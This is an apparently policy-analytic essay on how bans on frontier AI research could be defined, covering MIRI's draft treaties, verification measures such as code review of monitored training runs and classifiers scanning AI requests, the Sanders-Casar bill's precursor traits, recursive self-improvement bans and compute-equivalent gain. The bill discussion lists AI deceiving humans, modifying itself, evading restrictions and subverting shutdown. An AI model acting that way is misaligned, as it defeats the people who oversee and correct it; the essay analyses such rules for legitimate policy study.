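The book draft's definition of AI includes systems that work in unpredictable conditions, so a radar tracker or a weather forecasting system could count as AI even if it doesn't use machine learning. This is a small problem for radar engineers and meteorologists, since a sensible official would conclude that designing another Kalman filter is not research into an AI paradigm. Under the November draft, they don't have to rely on an official's judgment, because it exempts specialized applications and gives climate modeling as an example.

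That exemption doesn't help the programmer in item 4, since a matrix routine has no specific application. The November article spares the routine only because its effect on AI is likely to be modest. If the programmer found a way to halve the computation needed for every large matrix multiplication, the routine might count as Restricted, even though it would be just as useful for simulating bridges.

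The book draft names optimizers, which include the new stochastic gradient method in item 5. The proof alone does not make anything faster, but the mathematician will probably describe the method in the same paper.

The book draft therefore bans all three items that a ban should cover, and also items 4 and 5. The November article can spare all five harmless items only by allowing modest versions of items 6 and 8.

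### The Research Controls division

Both drafts leave these doubtful cases to a Research Controls division, with a representative from each member country. It interprets the categories, answers questions from researchers, and decides which research is Controlled and which is Banned. It can also change the definitions when conditions change.

Changes to the boundary of Restricted Research normally need higher approval. In the book draft, a 15-member council decides by majority vote if it can't reach a consensus within a day. In the November draft, the United States and China can each veto a change. Under both drafts, the 30-day emergency power to change the computation limits also applies to that boundary, so a legal topic could become Restricted overnight and legal again a month later.

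A division like this can respond to unforeseen inventions, which a fixed list of techniques can't do. Scher and colleagues compare it to the US agency that makes everyday decisions about nuclear secrets. The division could also help honest scientists if it answered questions quickly and published its answers. A mathematician, for example, could ask about a planned proof and rely on the reply.

Article VIII sets no deadline for an answer and gives the researcher no appeal. It also has no test for separating Controlled Research, whose results must go to an inspector, from Banned Research, which is not allowed at all. The Ninth Circuit objected to similar faults in the licensing of encryption software. Neither draft includes the American presumption that mathematics and theoretical physics are open, which has protected most scientists from the very broad wording of the nuclear law. MIRI could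 add a similar presumption without weakening the ban much, because officials could still override it for a particular result.

The penalties also need correcting. MIRI's *Article IX* and the November draft both require governments to punish people for conducting Restricted Research. That category includes Controlled Research, so on a literal reading, a scientist who reported every experiment to the inspectors could still face a penalty. MIRI presumably meant to punish only Banned Research and unreported Controlled Research.

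### A university course under the ban

Both drafts forbid governments to "assist, encourage, or share" Banned Research, and their examples include funding, supervising, teaching and publishing it. Scher and colleagues explain that the list is long because people may split a project between countries. A company in one country might hire someone in another to operate chips in a third, and each government should have to stop the part within its borders. Including teaching would restrict what university lecturers can tell their students.

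A course on how transformers work would probably stay legal, because Article VIII restricts improvements to training methods and the transformer would already exist when the treaty took effect. But neither draft has a cut-off date, so a lecturer might hesitate to teach a method published a month earlier.

The ban could cover later discoveries. Suppose a researcher in a country outside the treaty posts a better version of the Newton-Schulz iteration, and the Research Controls division bans it because of its use in Muon. A lecturer in numerical analysis could no longer teach it or explain its proof, even to students who wanted to simulate quarks and could find the paper online.

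Practical work would suffer more under the book draft. In a common exercise, students get a small language model and a fixed amount of computation, and try to reach the lowest loss they can. A student who beats the usual result has improved the efficiency of AI development. The November draft would not affect the exercise unless a student found a dramatic improvement. A doctoral thesis on a much more efficient architecture would be at risk under both drafts, and if officials banned the topic, the professor could not supervise the thesis either.

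Under Article IX, each government would keep in touch with researchers in areas "adjacent to Restricted Research", which probably include mathematical optimization and numerical linear algebra, and explain the categories to them. This contact would reduce confusion, but it could also lead to interviews with American and Chinese officials and to monitoring of researchers' employment. The book draft also included monitoring of their whereabouts. The November draft drops that and lets a researcher's own country oversee the interviews.

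Both drafts also require a secure system for reporting and containing "inadvertent discoveries". If the mathematician in item 5 noticed that the new method trained language models in a tenth of the usual time, he or she would report this confidentially instead of publishing it.

### Novelty as a test

MIRI's later papers do not settle where the boundary should be. Barnett wrote in August 2026 that governments would probably need some research restrictions to hold back AI for more than a few months, but he did not address their exact scope. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, also leaves that question aside and asks how governments could check each other's compliance with whatever restrictions they agreed on.

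The paper lists 28 measures. Some, such as rewards for whistleblowers, sting operations and search warrants, are meant to find secret projects. Others apply to known organizations with the relevant skills, such as today's AI companies, which might have to accept resident auditors or submit papers to officials before publication. The rest monitor chips or prevent the spread of algorithms, data and research-capable AI models.

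Several of these measures depend on the missing definition. For example, if researchers had to register their plans in advance, an official would have to judge from each plan whether the results would advance AI. Scher concedes that predicting the effects of research is inherently difficult. Data is also hard to classify. He suggests limiting the share of AI-generated text, the models that may produce it, or the subjects the data covers.

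One of the most promising measures needs less of a definition. It assumes that a team breaking the ban would make its discoveries on a small hidden cluster and then want to use a large one, where inspectors monitor the chips. The owner of the large cluster would have to submit the code for each training run, and a reviewer, perhaps an automated one, would ask two questions:

1. Did people already know this method?
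2. If not, is it irrelevant to frontier AI?

The run can go ahead if the answer to either question is yes. Otherwise the method is probably the product of illegal research.

The reviewer mostly has to compare the code with a record of existing methods, which is easier than predicting where an idea will lead. A reviewer of DeepSeek's training code could have found warp specialization there, even though an official could not have predicted from the 2014 combustion paper that AI developers would use it. The test also exempts most of the harmless items. Nobody would submit a convergence proof or a Kalman filter, because neither involves a training run on a monitored cluster.

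The second question raises some of the same difficulty as before. A weather forecaster might invent a network layer for data on a sphere, and the reviewer would have to decide whether it could help a language model. But the reviewer would face this decision only for new methods in monitored training runs, a much smaller set than all machine learning research.

The AI Technique Whitelist in the November draft is a stricter version of the same idea, and the book draft has no equivalent. Under the whitelist, the forecaster would need approval for the new layer even if the layer was useless for language.

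Both approaches require someone to decide when a method is new. Moonshot's version of Muon uses a scaling factor of 0.2, and DeepSeek's uses 0.18. Calling that a new technique would be absurd. The polynomials in *The Polar Express* are also different numbers in the same program, but they came from a new theorem and made training slightly more efficient. If the official record lists only "Muon", a company can keep substituting better numbers, but if it lists the exact numbers, engineers need permission for routine tuning.

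Trade secrets are another problem, because a method that a company invented before the treaty but never published would look new to an inspector. The company would have to reveal its secret methods at the start or stop using them in monitored runs. Revealing them to an international body would also expose them to more people who might misuse them.

The main weakness, which Scher acknowledges, is that reviewers see only monitored clusters, so a team could develop and use a method in a secret data center. About half the innovations in Barnett's 2025 catalogue needed less hardware than eight H100 chips, and Scher knows of no way to reliably find every cluster that small. The review would be least useful against item 7, because the purpose of training across many small clusters is to avoid the large ones.

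### MIRI's replies to its critics

Critics can object that Article VIII is too vague to obey, that careful scientists will abandon legal work to be safe, and that officials will decide which mathematics people may publish. MIRI accepts part of this. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and expect the restrictions to be somewhat broad within AI, though they hope for very little damage outside it.

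They argue that a ban is manageable because few people can advance the frontier. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical. Most of these people know whether they are trying to build a better frontier model, so vague wording would seldom confuse them. This is a good defence of a ban aimed at AI companies, but a weaker one of the book draft, which also covers mathematicians and engineers outside that group. Scher and colleagues put attendance at the top AI conferences at about 70,000, and think the number of people with basic technical knowledge of AI could be in the tens of millions.

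MIRI's second argument is that most researchers want to keep their jobs and obey the law. Scher guesses that a ban would cut the effort spent on frontier research to 1% to 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, a threefold gain in efficiency that now takes a year would take 10 to 100 years. The real slowdown would probably be smaller, because the people who remained could concentrate on the best ideas.

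The same obedience makes vague wording harmful. Scientists who take the law seriously are the most likely to avoid a legal topic because it is close to an illegal one, as Matheny warned about export controls. If Scher's guess is even roughly right, it also supports narrow wording, because most of the reduction would come from closing well-funded projects that are obviously trying to improve frontier models. A ban could then allow convergence proofs and still achieve most of its effect.

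MIRI also appeals to precedent. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given before the book came out, Scher (2025) called banning AI research "only a little crazy", because governments already restrict research on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. He also mentioned the old controls on cryptography and said that their constitutional status, like that of the nuclear secrecy law, remains ambiguous. Scher and colleagues add that precedents show that a measure is feasible, but not that it will work.

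Their most useful precedent for drafting may be the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on voluntary rules for combining DNA from different organisms. The rules prohibited certain experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes. Biologists could tell which organism they were using, so the rules were fairly easy to follow. The closest equivalent in AI would be a list of prohibited experiments, such as training a general-purpose language model with an unapproved architecture. Such a rule would cover the experiment in item 6 but not item 5, and it would not stop people from publishing ideas for others to test.

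The argument about the small number of researchers also holds only while humans do most of the research. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. Barnett warns that restrictions on human researchers would then be far less effective. Inspectors would have to monitor what people ask AI models to do, and Scher proposes automatic classifiers that scan the requests and answers. He thinks monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. But monitoring these requests also means monitoring the people who make them, such as a numerical analyst who asks a model for help with the Newton-Schulz iteration. The classifier would have to determine within seconds whether that request would "materially advance" the world toward superintelligence.

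## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and bans defined by capability or intent

A law can forbid AI systems with certain abilities, rather than classify research, and leave people free to study what they like. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar took this approach in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493), which they introduced on 23 September 2026.

Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. But several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed it, and Casar has since cited it when explaining how a narrower ban would work.

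### The definition of superintelligence

According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban building or deploying artificial superintelligence. The bill defines this as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The second definition is close to the one in MIRI's draft treaties.

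The sponsors had first announced a broader ban. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from early September, Sanders and Casar proposed to cover systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Resistbot's *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a petition that one supporter posted that month, notes that OpenAI's president had just declared the start of the AGI era. If he was right, the word "match" might have extended the ban to his company's existing models.

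Testing whether a system beats people in most domains is still hard, because the result depends on how the tester divides up human abilities. Suppose a model outperforms skilled people on 48 of 100 tasks, which makes it legal. If the tester merges ten similar tasks that the model failed into one, the score becomes 48 of 91, and the same model counts as a superintelligence.

The bill also has a scale-based part, which would pause work on systems trained with $10^{25}$ operations or more. That is far more computation than statisticians or radar engineers use, and it is the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.

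### The precursor traits

The part that matters most for research is a ban on any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason, a libertarian magazine, criticised the bill in November 2026 and reports that the text defines this as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and a system needs only one of them to be illegal. News reports and the sponsors' statements identify five:

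1. the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development
2. the capacity to help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
3. the capacity to deceive humans
4. the capacity to modify its own functions
5. the capacity to get around restrictions and hack into computers

Items 2 to 4 come from Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The sixth trait is probably the ability to subvert shutdown commands, which *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, gave as an example of a dangerous ability.

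Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even for internal use. Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison and companies a "corporate death penalty", according to the sponsors' summary. The sponsors compared the prison term to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

The criminal penalties also apply to people who break the law recklessly. In American criminal law, this usually means they knew of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and ignored it. The standard makes sense for AI developers, who often discover what a model can do only after training it. A rule that required intent would excuse a company that suspected its next model would have a forbidden trait and trained it anyway.

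Some of the listed traits occur in modest software. Pluribus, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook, bluffed well enough to beat professional players in 2019, and training it took about $150 of cloud computing. A spam filter that keeps learning from its user's corrections literally modifies its own functions. An official could reasonably exempt both programs because neither could lead to superintelligence, but only if a listed trait must also pass the general test and does not count as a precursor simply because it is on the list.

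### A compiler, a search program, a coding assistant and AlphaEvolve

The first trait comes closest to a ban on AI capabilities research, because it covers systems that do the research themselves. It could also cover much more, depending on how a court reads "automate", "greatly" and "process".

A compiler turns the code that a programmer writes into instructions for a chip. Programmers once did this by hand, so every compiler automates a step in AI research. Some also speed up training. PyTorch's developers reported in 2022 that their new compiler made training 43% faster on average across 163 open models. The bill applies only to AI systems, which ought to exclude compilers. But an optimizing compiler could fit the definition of AI in a 2020 US statute, which covers machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives that people set, because it decides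 which instructions are likely to run fastest.

Automated hyperparameter search replaces more of the researcher's judgment. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the step size, that a developer fixes before training begins. Three settings with five candidate values each give 125 combinations. A search program might try 30 of them, using the results so far to choose the next, and report the best. Researchers used to do all of this themselves. The hospital statistician might use the same program to set how strongly a regression penalises large weights.

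An AI company can use a coding assistant, a language model that writes software, to write training code, while a hospital uses the same model to fix a billing system. The bill bans a capability regardless of how the owner uses it, so the hospital's copy would be as illegal as the AI company's.

How much an assistant accelerates research depends on what else the research involves. If it speeds up a fraction $f$ of the work by a factor of $s$, the whole project speeds up by

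$$S=\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

Suppose programming takes 40% of a project's time and the assistant makes it ten times faster. The project then finishes $1/(0.6+0.04)\approx1.56$ times as fast. Even if programming took no time, the factor would be only 1.67, because the researchers would still have to run experiments and interpret the results. A lawyer could argue that the relevant measure is either the large speedup in programming or the moderate speedup in the whole project.

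AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is harder to describe as just a tool. The user supplies a program and an automatic way to score it. Google's Gemini language models propose changes, and the system scores the resulting programs and repeats the process with the best ones.

One of its discoveries was a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 64 for the method taught in schools. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method at two levels multiplies 4-by-4 matrices with $7\times7=49$. When the new scheme is applied repeatedly to large matrices of size $n$, the work grows as about $n^{2.792}$ instead of about $n^{2.807}$. This result falls entirely under item 4 because it is about matrices and is stated without reference to any application.

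AlphaEvolve also found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications in the software that trains Gemini. The routine became 23% faster and Gemini's training time fell by 1%, which implies the routine had taken up only about a twentieth of that time. The saving came from arranging the work to suit Google's chips, not from the 48-multiplication scheme. Google DeepMind said the system reduced weeks of expert engineering to days of automated experiments.

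An advocate of a ban might want to stop the second discovery and keep the first, but the bill can't separate them because it bans systems, and one system, AlphaEvolve, made both. The bill would forbid AlphaEvolve but still let a human publish either result.

| Tool | Automates a step of AI research? | Automates the whole process? | Greatly accelerates the whole process? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Yes | No | Yes, compared with writing machine code by hand |
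| Hyperparameter search | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Coding assistant | Yes | No | Debatable |
| AlphaEvolve | Yes | No | Not by the 1% saving alone |

If automating one step is enough, all four tools have the trait. If a system must automate the whole process, none of them does, but a company could then evade the ban by leaving one step to a person, such as approving the next experiment. The test of great acceleration depends on the starting point. Of the tools in the table, the compiler passes it most easily, even though nobody considers compilers dangerous after decades of use. Congress could specify that the comparison is with the tools available on a certain date. Compilers would then fail the test, but coding assistants would still pass it.

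Under the bill, test items 1 to 5 would all be legal, since a regression, a radar tracker, a weather model, a matrix routine and a proof do not carry out AI research. Items 6 and 7 would be mostly legal. A team could invent a more efficient architecture, or a way to train across distant clusters, and publish it after small experiments that produced no forbidden system. Item 8 would become illegal only when the recipe yields a model with one of the traits, or when someone applies it above $10^{25}$ operations. The bill therefore could not replace a research ban, since it would leave most algorithmic progress by humans legal.

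### Models already in use

Reason's main objection is that the bill would outlaw AI that people already use. It cites the sponsors' September press release, which said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers. It also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Reason accepts that people could argue about whether a doubling is "great", but points out that the word "automate" has no such qualification.

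The criticism is fair, and the recklessness standard makes it more serious. After the sponsors' statement, a company could hardly claim not to know that its model might have the first trait. Neither could a hospital that bought access to the model, or a student who downloaded an open model that writes machine-learning code.

The sponsors may not consider this a mistake. When they announced the bill, Casar described existing models as too powerful to control properly and called on Congress to ban such systems immediately. Yet according to Roll Call, he also told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he looked forward to medical breakthroughs.

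These positions are compatible if developers can remove the forbidden traits and keep the rest of the model. Sanders and Casar wanted the new department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. Removal is plausible for biological weapons, because a developer can leave the relevant papers out of the training data. It is much less so for AI research, which consists largely of programming, mathematics and reading papers. A model that could do none of these things would be of little use to a drug company. If removal proved impossible, hardly any leading model could qualify for a charter, and the temporary pause would become permanent for most of the industry.

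Supporters also defend vague terms in general. The Resistbot petition credits the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy with the argument that laws routinely regulate categories that need expert interpretation, and that proof of superintelligence may arrive too late. He is right that laws do this. A 1986 US statute bans chemicals whose structure is "substantially similar" to that of a listed drug, and chemists testify on both sides about what that means. But in 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors in these cases must prove the defendant knew either that the substance was controlled or that it had the features that made it so. The Sanders-Casar bill requires only recklessness, a lower standard, so it would give defendants less protection from an equally uncertain boundary.

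Some people who want strong regulation also criticize the bill. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who asked the Senate for an AI agency in 2023, argued in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), on the day of the announcement, that a permanent, unilateral ban goes too far. He thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years. A pause would still leave the problem of definition, because an agency would have to decide what to pause.

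### Bans on recursive self-improvement

In an interview released on 11 November, Casar called for a smaller law, a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He said it should be a priority for the next Congress and might attract Republicans. When the interviewer asked how it would work, he pointed to the September bill. According to Reason, that bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and does not define it.

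Representative Ro Khanna plans to introduce a similar bill, the Human Control Over AI Act. It would prohibit self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until the federal government has safeguards in place, according to Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026). Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) also describes the ban as temporary.

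A legislator might ban systems that help build a better version of themselves, which then does the same. This definition would spare the hospital's hyperparameter search, because a better regression does not improve the search program, but it would not spare every compiler. GCC, a widely used free compiler, compiles its own source code. When its programmers add a better optimization, the old version compiles the new one, which then recompiles itself and can run faster as a result. The improvement stops there until a person writes another optimization.

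AlphaEvolve fits the definition better. It shortened the training of Gemini, the model that proposes AlphaEvolve's changes, and a better Gemini should make AlphaEvolve better. But people chose the problem, checked the answer and decided to train the next model. If the law covered only loops without people in them, a company could avoid it by paying someone to approve every round. If the law exempted only loops in which people play a meaningful part, a court would have to decide how much checking is meaningful when a system proposes thousands of changes a day.

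Even so, a ban on the loop restricts bystanders much less than a ban on the capacity. The hospital could keep its coding assistant, since it doesn't use the assistant to build a better one. Mathematicians could use AI models to look for matrix-multiplication schemes. All eight test items would be legal if people did the work, but items 6 to 8 would be illegal if an AI system did them to improve its own successor. This leaves much AI research legal today, but the share will shrink if Scher is right that AI systems will soon do a substantial part of that research.

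Britain may take a different approach to precursors. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported that bills in both Britain and the United States sought to ban superintelligence. *UK ASI Draft Bill* announces a text that the campaign group ControlAI wrote with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. The text would prohibit the development of superintelligence but only "monitor and restrict" its precursors. The announcement defines neither superintelligence nor precursors, so the test items can't be checked against it. If a vague definition of precursors wrongly included a coding assistant, a company under a monitoring rule might have to file a report, whereas an American company could face prosecution.

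### Making it illegal to try

A law could depend on what developers are trying to build instead of what their system can do. It might criminalize trying to create AGI, paying someone to do so, or conspiring to do so. The ban would apply whatever chips or techniques the researchers used.

A ban defined by capability or intent could slow research even if people could evade it. Most researchers want to publish their work and feel that society approves of it, and few would join a project that was plainly a crime. The police would also have a reason to investigate such a project. Yudkowsky and Soares make much the same argument for banning publication.

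Criminal courts judge intentions all the time, even though nobody can see them. Whether a killing is murder can depend on what the killer meant to do, and whether it was self-defence can depend on what the killer believed. A group that hires nuclear physicists in order to blow up a city commits a crime well before it obtains any uranium. Intent also matters for the heaviest penalties under the nuclear secrecy law.

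However, a court can act only on an intention that a prosecutor can prove, and prosecutors sometimes settle for manslaughter because they doubt they can prove murder. A rule about "AI" has a further problem. Everyone in a murder trial agrees on what a death is, but people who sincerely try to follow the rule can understand "AI" in quite different ways. A more precise definition may leave out something its drafters wanted to cover. For example, if AGI means a system that pursues goals in the world, a company could still build a general-purpose AI scientist that only answers questions.

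Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 is an encouraging precedent, since its broad wording has survived decades of new technology with only a few amendments. But someone who breaks into a computer usually leaves records, and the lack of permission is good evidence of intent. Someone trying to build AGI does much the same things as any other machine-learning engineer, at least for the first few years. Most disputes over an AI ban would also never reach a judge, because companies usually prefer to withdraw or negotiate, so the advice of cautious lawyers would set the boundary in practice.

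### One theorem, two mathematicians

Suppose two mathematicians prove the theorem in item 5, that a new stochastic gradient method converges. One works for an AI company and wants to train a better frontier model. The other is an academic who finds the problem interesting. A law that punished only people with a forbidden purpose would spare the academic completely, unlike any of the broader topic-based definitions. But the two proofs could be identical, and the company can read the academic's paper, so the law would stop the company from funding the proof but not from using it.

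The academic's liability depends largely on the mental state that the law requires. American criminal law often distinguishes purpose from knowledge and recklessness. If knowledge were enough, the academic might become a criminal after the company emailed to explain how it would use the method. If recklessness were enough, the academic would only have to be aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that the theorem would help someone build AGI. Since Muon's success, anyone who works on optimizers knows that AI companies may adopt a good one. The defence would have to persuade a jury that the risk was small or that the value of the mathematics justified it.

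Researchers' motives are also mixed. Mathematicians often mention deep learning in a paper's introduction because it attracts readers and grants, even when they care little about the application. Under an intent-based ban, that mention would be evidence of intent. Mathematicians would leave it out, and officials would learn less about which results mattered to AI.

At first, prosecutors would have little trouble proving the leading companies' intent. OpenAI's 2018 charter says the company will try to build AGI directly. After a ban, nobody would write such a sentence. The team in item 8 could describe its reinforcement-learning recipe as a way to improve a mathematics tutor, and some of its members might believe that.

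The prosecutor would then have to infer the aim from the team's conduct. It would look suspicious if a company spent a billion dollars on a tutor with a few thousand customers, or tested its tutor on chemistry, law and programming. Courts infer intent from this kind of evidence in fraud cases. But the evidence here is the size of the computation and the generality of the model, so without a confession or a leaked message, the court would be applying a definition based on scale or function rather than intent.

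An intent test is more useful as an addition to a capability test than as a replacement for it. A law could forbid people to use an AI system for the purpose of making general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train. The compiler's author and the hospital would not break this law. Google DeepMind could use AlphaEvolve to search for ways to multiply matrices, but not to improve Gemini's training software. The company's instructions to the system would often be enough to prove the purpose.

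That evidence becomes weaker as the instructions become more general. A company might ask an AI system to reduce its electricity bill, and the system might design a more efficient architecture for the company's language model. No one would have set out to do AI capabilities research, and a prosecutor would have to show that someone at the company expected the result or ignored the risk.

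## Measuring whether a result improves AI

If the law depended on a measurement, a prosecutor would not have to prove anyone's purpose. The law could forbid any result that lowers the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability. This would be a function-based definition with a numerical measure, which would be the same whether the result came from a company's engineer or an academic. AI researchers already calculate a measure that might work.

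### Compute-equivalent gain

The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is how many times as much computation the old method would need to match the new one's performance. If the old method needs $2\times10^{20}$ FLOP to reach a certain loss and the new one needs $10^{20}$, the gain is 2.

Researchers often estimate the gain from a scaling law, a curve that they fit to training runs of different sizes:

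$$L(C)=E+A\,C^{-b}$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $C$ is the computation used in training. The floor $E$ is the loss that would remain however much computation a developer used, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest, $A\,C^{-b}$, is the reducible loss. The exponent $b$ is small, so each further reduction takes far more computation.

Suppose a new method cuts the reducible loss by a fraction $r$. The old method would need $g$ times as much computation to match it, where

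$$A\,(gC)^{-b}=(1-r)\,A\,C^{-b},\qquad\text{so}\qquad g=(1-r)^{-1/b}$$

If $b$ is 0.05, a method that cuts the reducible loss by 3% has a gain of $0.97^{-20}$, or about 1.84. With a floor of 1.9, such a method could lower the loss from 2.90 to 2.87. A user would hardly notice the difference, but it equals nearly seven months of progress at the threefold yearly rate Scher and colleagues assume. A ban that did not cover such small changes in loss would miss much of the progress it was meant to stop.

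The gain depends heavily on the exponent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* collects recent fits, all of them higher than 0.05. The same 3% cut gives a gain of 1.39 times at an exponent of 0.093, but only 1.22 times at 0.154. The floor is also uncertain because nobody can observe it directly, and published estimates for web text range from 1.68 to 2.01. With a floor of 1.7 instead of 1.9, the drop from 2.90 to 2.87 is 2.5% of the reducible loss, and the gain at an exponent of 0.093 falls from 1.39 to 1.31. If the law set its threshold at 1.35, two experts could disagree about whether the same experiment was a crime.

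Small gains are also hard to detect. At an exponent of 0.093, a gain of 1.1 is a drop of about 0.009 in this example. Changing only the random starting values of a small model can shift its result by a few thousandths, so an inspector would need several runs of each method.

### Finding out after the experiment

Researchers have to run an experiment to learn the gain, so the forbidden work is finished before anyone can identify it. Suppose a team tries 20 changes to a network's architecture, and 19 do nothing while one has a gain of 1.84. A law against the result would make the team guilty because one change happened to work, while a law against the attempt would cover all 20 experiments and depend on the team's intent.

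MIRI's procedure for inadvertent discoveries would help an honest team. Reviewing research plans beforehand would not solve the problem, because officials would have to predict the number the experiment is meant to produce.

A ban of this kind would also reverse researchers' usual incentive to make their gains look large. Careless tuning of the old method makes the new one look better. Under the ban, a team could instead tune the old method carefully and the new one badly to make its gain look small. The effect might be considerable, since equal tuning removed most of the advantage examined in *Tune the Baseline First*. The team could also publish the architecture without a comparison and leave readers to measure the gain.

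### Gains that grow with scale

Even an honest measurement may apply only to models of the size the team tested. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues studied this problem in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They were trying to explain an estimate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), that better algorithms made pretraining about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

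In one study, researchers trained a small transformer repeatedly, undoing one improvement at a time, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach a fixed loss. Most of the improvements were worth less than a factor of 2. The separate gains, including the switch to the transformer from an older design, multiply to a factor of 21.7, but the improvements together achieved only 7.9. The gain from a method therefore depends on which other methods are already in use, and a dozen methods that each give a gain of 1.1 may together give less than the product of their gains.

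They then compared designs at different scales. The older design was the LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. The researchers trained LSTMs and transformers with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters on the same collection of web text, choosing suitable step sizes for each design. The fitted exponent was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for transformers. When the exponents differ, the gain is no longer a single number:

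$$g(C)\ \propto\ C^{\,1-b_{\text{old}}/b_{\text{new}}}=C^{\,1-0.067/0.093}\approx C^{\,0.28}$$

Each tenfold increase in computation nearly doubles the transformer's efficiency gain over the LSTM. At a reducible loss of 3.4, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient, and at 2.5 it was 29 times as efficient. For a training run of $1.3\times10^{22}$ FLOP, which the researchers take as typical of 2023, they estimate that switching from an LSTM to an early transformer increased efficiency by a factor of 352.

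That last figure is a fragile extrapolation from runs of around $10^{17}$ FLOP, and the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. The researchers estimate a total gain of 3,360 from all the methods they considered. When they changed the difference between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at $10^{16}$ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860.

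Most other improvements seemed to help about equally at every scale. Undoing several later refinements of the transformer changed the scaling exponent only from 0.093 to 0.089, and switching between two common optimizers also barely changed it. A small-scale test may therefore give a fair estimate of a new optimizer's benefit but could badly underestimate that of a new architecture.

If the law set the limit at a gain of 10, the transformer would have been legal based on the smaller comparison and illegal based on the larger one. To measure the gain at frontier scale, an official would have to train a very large model with the method that the ban might cover. Small tests can also overstate a method's gain. Scher notes that AI developers report that many ideas that do well in small experiments scale poorly. Gundlach and colleagues add that some methods might make small models worse and large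 ones better, and such a method would look harmless in a small test.

Legislators would also have to choose the old method against which new results are measured. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger transformers with a "mixture of experts", which uses only part of the network for each token. The gain from this design grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a factor of 2 when measured against ordinary transformers. A fixed standard would become outdated, and even a method worse than current practice could then count as a large gain. If officials kept updating the standard to the best known method, a company could make a long series of small improvements without ever exceeding the limit.

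### FlashAttention

Some advances make training faster without reducing the number of operations. For example, FlashAttention (Dao et al., 2022) speeds up attention, the step in which a transformer compares tokens with each other.

For each token, attention computes a weight for every earlier token and takes a weighted average of the numbers that represent them. A text of 8,000 tokens needs a weight table with 64 million entries, and a large model fills many such tables. The arithmetic is quick, but the table doesn't fit in the small, fast memory beside the GPU's processors. Older programs wrote it to the GPU's larger, slower memory and read it back for the next step, so the processors spent much of their time waiting.

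FlashAttention works through the tokens in blocks that fit in the fast memory, keeping two running totals instead of storing the whole table. Suppose the weights are 1, 3, 4 and 2, and the values to average are 10, 20, 5 and 30. The first block contains the first two tokens, so its weighted sum is $1\times10+3\times20=70$ and its weights total 4. The second block adds $4\times5+2\times30=80$ to the sum and 6 to the total. The average is $150/10=15$, the same as if the program had kept all four weights until the end. The real program also rescales the totals along the way so very large numbers don't cause errors.

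During training, the backward pass needs the attention weights again, and FlashAttention recomputes them instead of reading them from slow memory. In one test by Dao and colleagues, FlashAttention increased the number of operations from about 67 billion to 75 billion but cut memory traffic from 40 gigabytes to 4.4 and running time from 42 milliseconds to 7.

FlashAttention produces the same output as standard attention apart from rounding, so the model reaches the same loss after the same number of steps. A test that counts operations would give it a gain of 1, or slightly less because it recomputes some intermediate values. Several of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue that needed negligible computation to develop are similar.

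A law could measure time or money instead. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, programmers already compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. METR classified the 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026, according to 4o4-ai. An official could run the same kind of test quickly, and it would detect a faster way to use memory as well as a better optimizer.

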